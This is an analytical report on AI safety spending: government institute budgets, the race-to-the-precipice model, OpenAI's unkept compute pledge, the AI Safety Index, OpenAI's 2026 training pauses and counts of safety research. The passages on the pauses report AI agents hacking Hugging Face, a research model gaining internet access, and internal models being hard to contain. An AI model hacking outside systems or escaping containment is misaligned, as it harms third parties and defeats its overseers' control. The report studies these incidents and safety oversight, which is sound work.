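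The table lists the main public programs. The amounts cover different periods, so they are only a rough guide to which country spends the most.

| Program | Size | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, and another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Testing and research |
| Alignment Project, led by the UK institute | Up to £27 million, including money from partners | Research grants |
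| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 | Testing and standards |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Enforcing the EU's AI law and promoting AI |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | Research |

The British institute's £240 million comes from a settlement reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government's spending review covers three years of day-to-day spending and four years of investment, so the institute gets £60 million to £80 million a year. By March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of Britain's science department, DSIT (2026).

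HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million as part of a package. Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) reports that the package also included £165 million for biosecurity. Another £130 million went to two cybersecurity programs, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Whether those programs count as AI safety work is debatable, because better defenses for a hospital's computers help against all hackers, whether or not they use AI.

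Even if Britain spent the institute's whole £360 million (about $480 million) in one year, that would be less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

The American center is much smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If voters reward only the prevention they can see, not publishing makes the center's budget harder to defend.

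PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Computer Weekly reports that the British institute will also move closer to the head of government, by joining the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Such a move could give testers more influence over policy but make it harder for them to publish results that embarrass the government.

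In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would put the American center into law and authorize money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorizing money only permits Congress to spend it, and a separate law has to provide the funds.

In 2024, Japan opened an AI safety institute inside a government information technology agency. The institute publishes guides to testing AI systems. China's nearest equivalent, launched in 2025, is a network of existing universities and research institutes.

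### Paying for research and paying for enforcement

Most of these programs study or test AI and have no power to punish companies. The British institute depends on agreements with developers for access to their models, and it can't order a company to delay a release.

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of public money for research. Narayan (2026), then a British science minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the project would distribute up to £27 million. Not all of that comes from taxpayers. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total.

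Canada contributes C$1 million to a global AI safety initiative. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each get C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. One of them will study how to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Pooling money like this is one way to address the free-rider problem, though the sums are still small.

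The EU's AI Office mainly enforces rules. Since August 2026, it has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. But its headcount overstates its safety effort, because the office also promotes European AI and only one of its units specializes in AI safety.

A regulator's budget can also understate how much it adds to safety spending. If a rule makes ten companies each spend $20 million more a year on testing, safety spending rises by $200 million a year, even if the regulator itself costs only $20 million. Britain pays for much of its safety work directly, while the EU makes companies pay for more of theirs. Comparing only the two public budgets would therefore make the EU look less committed to safety than it is.

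### Comparison with public spending on AI in general

The United States government spends far more on using AI than on its safety center. In a study for the Brookings Institution, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, with a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion, or almost 99%, the health department for $138 million, and NASA for $45 million.

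Potential value is what the government would pay if it used every option and placed every order that the contracts allow. Suppose the Army signs a five-year contract for AI software with a ceiling of $100 million, then orders $8 million worth in the first year. The contract adds $100 million to potential value but only $8 million to obligations, which are what the government has committed to pay. If the Army then changes supplier, it never spends the other $92 million under that contract.

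Obligations in the Brookings study came to $7.2 billion, about 8% of the potential value. That is still close to $2.9 billion a year, nearly 300 times the safety center's 2024 allowance. The ratio is approximate because a keyword search can miss AI contracts that use other words and include contracts in which AI plays a minor part. Many of the contracts are probably for AI tools for government use rather than for making AI more capable, and some may pay for safety testing. Other American agencies also fund research on making AI reliable, so the center's allowance isn't all the government spends on AI safety.

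Obligations were more than ten times higher than in the previous Brookings study, but the new study covers about 30 months and the old one about 20, so obligations per month grew about sevenfold.

Science budgets show a similar preference for using AI. In *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kovac (2026) reports that the government pledged this money even though total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is half of what Shulman and Thornley recommend the United States spend on AI safety and governance over ten years.

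The gap is narrower in Britain. The country's main research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to a government announcement republished by UKPOL. That is £400 million a year, five to seven times the safety institute's yearly budget before the October increase. Westminster Brief reports that the government is also putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware. The two totals may overlap.

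### Whether governments should already be spending more

Public programs are new, so their small budgets may partly reflect their age. Britain's began as a taskforce with £100 million in 2023, and the government has since promised its successor £360 million. But the American center shows that a new program won't necessarily grow. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain may be fairly close to one modest target, Shulman and Thornley's proposal of up to $1 billion. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so an American institute funded on the same scale would get roughly $630 million to $840 million a year. Jones's estimate of more than $310 billion is far more than either country could spend.

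Some people think AI companies should pay instead, since they create the risk and have the money. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for Britain's new biosecurity lab, alongside £100 million from the government. If those resources are mostly free use of AI models, they may cost the companies much less than £200 million. Voluntary contributions also give companies some influence over the people who are supposed to check their work. Compulsory fees would reduce that problem. In the United States, drug companies already pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines. Making companies pay would still leave open the question of how much safety work there should be.

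The objection that governments lack the expertise to spend more money well is harder to answer. The British institute has shown that a government can hire people able to test the most advanced models, but it has lost some of its best researchers to Resolution. Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is larger than the institute's yearly budget was before the October increase.

Governments can partly get around this by funding outside researchers, as the Alignment Project does. That requires fewer specialists on the public payroll, though someone in government still has to judge which projects are worth funding. Testing unreleased models is harder to outsource, because it often involves company secrets and information that could help someone build a weapon. A government that wants to do much more of this testing would probably have to raise pay for technical staff as well as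 the institute's budget.

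## Why AI companies may spend too little on safety

Government institutes mostly test a model only if its developer lets them, so companies still decide how much care to take. A company that spends extra time making a model safe loses sales during the delay. If it skips that work and the model causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on other people. Competition makes this worse, because a careful company can lose customers to a careless one. AI companies have broken or weakened several safety promises, as we would expect given these incentives. But OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026, which is harder to explain this way.

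### Who pays for delay and who pays for an accident

Economists use the term "externality" for a harm that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. Suppose a company could delay a new model by three months for more testing. The delay would cost it $1 billion in profit and lower the chance of a major accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $500 billion of damage, so the delay would save society $5 billion on average. But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the delay saves it $500 million on average. Releasing the model on time is then more profitable, even if everyone at the company has judged the risk correctly.

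A company may avoid paying for most of the harm its AI causes because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, such harm is often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. If someone uses an AI model to make fake sexual images of a classmate, the company that built the model may never hear about it. Lawsuits also can't make a company pay for the worst accidents. Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, could in theory pay for an accident that caused $500 billion in damage, but nobody could collect damages for human extinction.

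Companies may also overestimate what a delay costs society. Some customers who would have bought the delayed model will buy a rival's instead. The company loses those sales, but the customers still get a model and the rival gains the revenue, so part of the $1 billion isn't a cost to society.

AI can also create benefits that its developers aren't paid for. If a model helped cure a disease, its developer would collect only part of the value through its prices, and so might have too little reason to hurry. Whether companies move too fast overall therefore depends on whether these benefits are smaller than the harms companies don't pay for. This is another form of the disagreement about how large the risk is.

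### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models how competition affects safety even when a disaster would hurt the competitors as much as anyone. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

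| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as rising from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

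The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so

gain = (ε/µ) × *s* × *e*

But the team might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, so

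loss = ε/*n*

Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. The better chance of winning adds 0.008 to its expected value and the greater risk of disaster subtracts 0.005, so the team makes the cut. Its rival has the same reason to cut, and both continue until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although either team would have chosen complete safety if it had been alone. If they could agree to be completely safe, each would have an expected value of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

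The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger here because each team is less likely to win by default, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Hostility raises it because each team values a rival's success less. More surprisingly, information can raise it too. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by cutting corners. And if everyone's capability is public, the leading team has to cut corners when a rival is close behind.

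However, adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. When skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

### How far the model applies to real companies

The result depends heavily on enmity, *e*. In the simplest case, with two teams, halving it removes the danger entirely. If a disaster means extinction, an *e* near 1 seems absurd for the people involved, since almost anyone would rather see a competitor succeed than die. It is less absurd for shareholders, who can lose their whole investment either way. A company whose owners only fear bankruptcy could therefore behave as if it hated its rivals.

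The model also has a single race with one winner. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars a quarter, and a company that falls behind can catch up with its next model. This should weaken the pressure to cut corners on safety, unless AI systems that improve themselves give the leader a lasting advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing as a plan to build such systems and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to build them. A company that believes this is in a race close to the one in the model.

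In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, whereas real companies can watch one another and respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms decide how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low, but a high enough risk rules this out. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to keep, because a firm will hold back only if it can see that its rival is doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that secrecy is safer therefore probably holds only where companies have no hope of cooperating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a realistic lag before rivals can observe what a company has built internally.

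People seem to behave somewhat as the race model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which a risky move sped them up but raised their own risk of failure. Players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. Since the risk fell on the player who took it, externalities can't explain the result. But the experiment left out pressures that companies can face, such as regulation and employees threatening to resign.

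### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to that much. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, even though its total use was far below the promised level.

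The promise was vague as well as unfulfilled. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total, so OpenAI could have kept its word while giving safety a shrinking share of its computing power.

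Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI could in principle have delivered most of the computing power later, since less than one of the four years had passed, but disbanding the team made that defense much weaker.

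Office politics may partly explain the team's shortage of chips. Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse afterward, because the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue on its behalf. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the promise had no agreed measure, outside auditor or penalty for breaking it, so safety researchers had to compete for scarce chips with teams whose work would bring in revenue.

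Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. Such testing is safety work, but it is closely tied to the next product. This preference is to be expected under the externality argument, because a company gets more of the benefit from fixing its own next model than from theoretical work that could make everyone's future models safer.

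### What companies disclose about safety spending

Three years later, outsiders still can't check such a promise. There appear to be no comparable public figures for the share of staff, computing power or budget that frontier AI companies devoted to safety in 2025 or 2026. The LessWrong survey's total for 2024 was only a rough estimate.

Anthropic's stock market listing was an obvious occasion to publish a figure for safety spending. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) don't state what share of spending, or of anything else, goes to safety, and none of the ten main points in Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing is about a safety budget. The opening pages do explain that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI.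 A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of its directors. Mowshowitz considers the trust good for governance but not a body for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

The filing is more specific about computing power. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on it, while Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Some of this computing power will be used for safety experiments, but neither total shows how much.

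In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. This is the one recent figure that sounds like a share of total computing power spent on safety, but it is relative only to the monitored activity. If that activity accounted for a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use about 2% of the total. That is a substantial amount, but it is unrelated to the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023.

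Even an official figure for safety spending would need a careful definition of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer and also easier to sell, and a company could report a larger safety share by relabeling capabilities research.

### The AI Safety Index

In the absence of spending figures, the most systematic comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, staff collected public documents and answers to a company survey. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The published scores are averages on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

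| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

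The top three companies' scores barely changed in half a year. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because of a change of 0.03 points, which is surely too small to mean anything. xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell by enough to take more seriously, though the December edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), used slightly fewer indicators.

The index's grades matter less here than its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. The race model predicts this, because a company that would stop if it were alone won't stop if a rival would take its place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system was eroding before governments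 had built anything durable to replace it.

The index has limits as a measure of effort. Each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators, and individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one reviewer runs an advocacy group that does the same. A company that documents its work thoroughly may also outscore one that does equally good work in private. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's pauses and before either company announced arrangements to embed outside assessors.

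### Safety that customers will pay for

AI companies have a financial reason to make their models safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to businesses, which lose money when the AI misbehaves. A safer model saves them money, so the developer can charge more for it. Suppose errors cost each of 1,000 law firms $100,000 a year. A developer that halved those errors could charge the firms up to $50 million more a year in total, so it could profit from spending $20 million to do so. The paper also finds that competition among the businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. Competition among developers can have the opposite effect.

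But the developer can charge customers only for preventing harm that they would otherwise bear. A law firm loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to help design a pathogen, and it might prefer a cheaper model without the safeguards against that. Customers will therefore pay for reliability much more readily than for protection against catastrophe. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got higher grades in the index for limiting current harms than for existential safety.

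Companies also publish safety research that their rivals can use for free. A company that considered only its own profits on each project would have little reason to do this. The Superalignment team released a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, and the index credits Anthropic's technical safety research. Publishing may increase profits indirectly, by attracting researchers who want their work to be read or by improving a company's standing with regulators. Some people at these companies also care about the risk itself. The calculation about delay doesn't include that motive, but it can influence what a company does when its founders keep control.

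### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: OpenAI's own agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

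OpenAI's new monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI's pause came at a bad time commercially. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed. In the experiment, players in this position took more risks, but OpenAI slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which was ahead on revenue, argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

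OpenAI may have given up less by pausing than it seemed. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI was also short of chips, and chips not used for training can serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Liu quotes skeptics who pointed out that outsiders can't tell a pause for safety from a training run that went badly. But a company with a failed run would have had little reason to publicize it alongside its own security failure.

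OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the permanent changes that followed the pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

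### Outside assessors and worried staff

Both companies have since let outsiders see more of their work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six people from METR now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic, which compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups choose what to publish, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

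Assessors like these could reduce the problem of hidden capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since each company would have better reason to believe the other's claims about its unreleased models. But these assessors have less authority than bank examiners. A bank can't legally turn examiners away, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's permission.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) suggests what assessors might find. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and people with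 direct knowledge feared they would put profit first.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common this view is, but the number of employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that many others are also concerned about the pace.

The companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would reduce their sales, but a company that uses a powerful model to speed up its own research keeps much of the benefit, while outsiders still bear the risk that the model escapes. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. The spokesperson gave the example of delaying a recent model's early training to allow for more security.

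### Changed incentives or pressure from events

The timing suggests that OpenAI paused mostly in response to incidents. Up to June 2026, the leading companies were weakening their promises to pause. OpenAI first paused within weeks of a hack by its own agents, and it paused again after another containment failure. If its incentives had already changed, it would probably have strengthened its monitoring before July.

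Still, accidents can change a company's incentives. A company whose agents have broken into another firm's systems has learned that some of the harm can fall on the company itself, through investigations, resignations and angry customers. In the earlier example, if the company expected to bear a quarter of the $500 billion instead of a tenth, the delay would save it $1.25 billion and become worth its cost. This pressure works best against accidents that are embarrassing but survivable. It does much less to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no one alive to hold the company responsible, and it may fade if a year passes without an incident.

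Some of the new measures would be awkward to reverse. Monitoring has become part of how OpenAI trains models, and the company would have to explain why if it dismissed its assessors. It is less clear whether either company would give up a lead when nothing has gone wrong recently. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down alone, and wants the other limits to apply across the industry.

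OpenAI makes much the same argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the company's proposal that all developers show their safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability, because a company that holds back alone falls behind. Both companies are in effect describing the race model and asking for the agreement that the teams in that model couldn't make. The proposal from OpenAI doesn't yet specify where the first limit would be or what a company would have to show to pass it.

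## How much AI research, and how many researchers, are devoted to safety

AI companies don't publish comparable figures for safety spending, but outsiders can count research papers and estimate how many people work on safety. By both measures, the field is small but growing. About 2% of AI papers through 2023 concerned safety, broadly defined, and a 2025 count found the equivalent of about 1,100 people working on it full-time. The headcount probably misses most university researchers, and some of the papers may describe work that mainly makes AI more capable.

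### Safety's share of AI papers

The 2% figure comes from ETO, which used software to sort the papers. According to ETO's account of its method, analysts at Georgetown first labeled a sample of papers as safety research or not. ETO then wrote simple rules, such as keyword searches, to predict the analysts' labels, and kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%. It used these rules to roughly label a larger set of papers, then trained a model on those labels to sort every English-language AI paper in its database. The figure is therefore an estimate, and it leaves out papers published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private.

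ETO found about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023. Safety research grew 312% over that period, or about 33% a year. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, growing at least 15% a year. If safety research kept growing by 33% a year and the whole field by 15%, safety's share would reach 4% in about five years.

ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, show that safety papers with Chinese authors increased by 365% and those with American authors by 66%, though Americans still wrote more over the whole period (11,829 against 6,772). The American total doesn't fit well with ETO's earlier figures, in which Americans contributed to 30% of the 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total, but it fell by about 1,700, so ETO's data or its model probably changed.

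The count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences gives a much higher share, 8.3% in 2026, even though it excludes work on fairness and much of the work on reliability. It covers later years and a small, prestigious part of the field. ETO's database also includes many papers that apply AI to other subjects, such as detecting crop disease in photographs, and few of those have reason to discuss safety.

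### How the definition changes the share

The conference count classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers over eight years, or 4.2%, as safety research. Of these, 298 were about adversarial robustness, keeping a model reliable when someone feeds it misleading inputs. Excluding them lowers the share to 3.6%. Another 657 were about interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, and excluding those too lowers the share to 2.5%.

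The definition also affects how fast safety research seems to grow. The invented figures below are for a conference that accepts 1,000 papers a year.

| What counts as safety | Share in year 1 | Share in year 5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control of AI models | 0.5% | 4% | 8-fold |
| The above and robustness | 2% | 6.5% | 3.3-fold |
| The above and fairness | 4% | 9% | 2.3-fold |
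| The above and privacy | 6% | 11.5% | 1.9-fold |

The narrowest definition gives the smallest share and the fastest growth because it leaves out the older topics, which started larger and grew slowly. ETO's definition is closest to the one in the third row, since it excludes most research on privacy.

### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most cited headcount. It lists every safety organization McAleese could find and estimates the number of staff at each, mostly from the organization's website. It counts full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

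| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth fitted to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 21% |
| Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 | About 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | |

Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years would be growth of 40% a year, faster than either fitted rate. But the 2025 search probably found organizations that the 2022 search had missed. If so, the rates in the last column are the better guide.

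The headcounts for individual organizations are rough. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that it had about 18 technical staff working on safety, but it was listed with 10. Someone at a Cambridge center listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, with 10 people and then with 40.

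The technical list has a bigger gap in its count of company staff. It includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The OpenAI figure is smaller than one team of about 25 that the company disbanded in 2024. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. If the true number at these four companies were 350 instead of 90, the technical total would be about 880.

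McAleese's technical list probably misses even more people at universities. Two of the three conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. Even if each paper added only one author who wasn't on any other, those authors would outnumber the people on the list. Of the 954 papers whose full text was available, only 150 had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. Most of the growth in papers has therefore come from people whom a list of safety organizations would miss. Many of them may write one safety paper and then return to other subjects, so counting each as a full-time safety researcher would overstate the total.

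MATS, the training program, paid a contractor for a new count in spring 2026 and planned to publish the results later in the year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor, describes the difficulties of the work. One person held senior positions at four organizations, so adding up staff lists would count that person four times. A program for young researchers spends perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort on AI risk and the rest on subjects such as climate and global health. The contractor, who worked almost entirely from public information, was surprised to find that xAI and DeepSeek had practically no safety teams.

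Fellowships are adding people quickly, though a fellow who stays for a few months counts for much less than one full-time researcher. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's program since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. It is less clear how many fellows stay in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 former fellows from several programs, but does not establish what share still work on safety one, two or three years later.

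### When capabilities research is labeled as safety

Even an exact count of the work labeled as safety would be misleading if much of it were really capabilities work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They began by measuring general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics and reading, put every test on the same scale, and combined the results into one number for each model:

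capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's standardized score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, which sets them to spread the models out as much as possible. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

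ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A benchmark with a correlation that high gives almost the same ranking as a test of general ability.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
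|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31% |
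| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability (tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another). A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and report this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind did something similar with a bias test that had a 77% correlation with capability.

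A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer whatever the cause, so a property can be important even when the correlation is high. But if larger models will fix the problem anyway, safety researchers can probably achieve more by working on other problems. The negative correlations point to problems that get worse as models improve, such as telling users what they want to hear.

Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing happens because people assume anything a safety team publishes is safety research, because companies want good publicity, and because researchers want to appeal to grantmakers. This is their opinion, as they measured benchmarks and didn't study how often anyone relabels research to win a grant.

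Relabeling capabilities research as safety is unlikely to explain all the growth in safety papers. Even if half of the conference safety papers in 2026 were capabilities research and none were in 2019, the true share of safety papers would still have risen roughly 14-fold, from 0.3% to about 4.2%.

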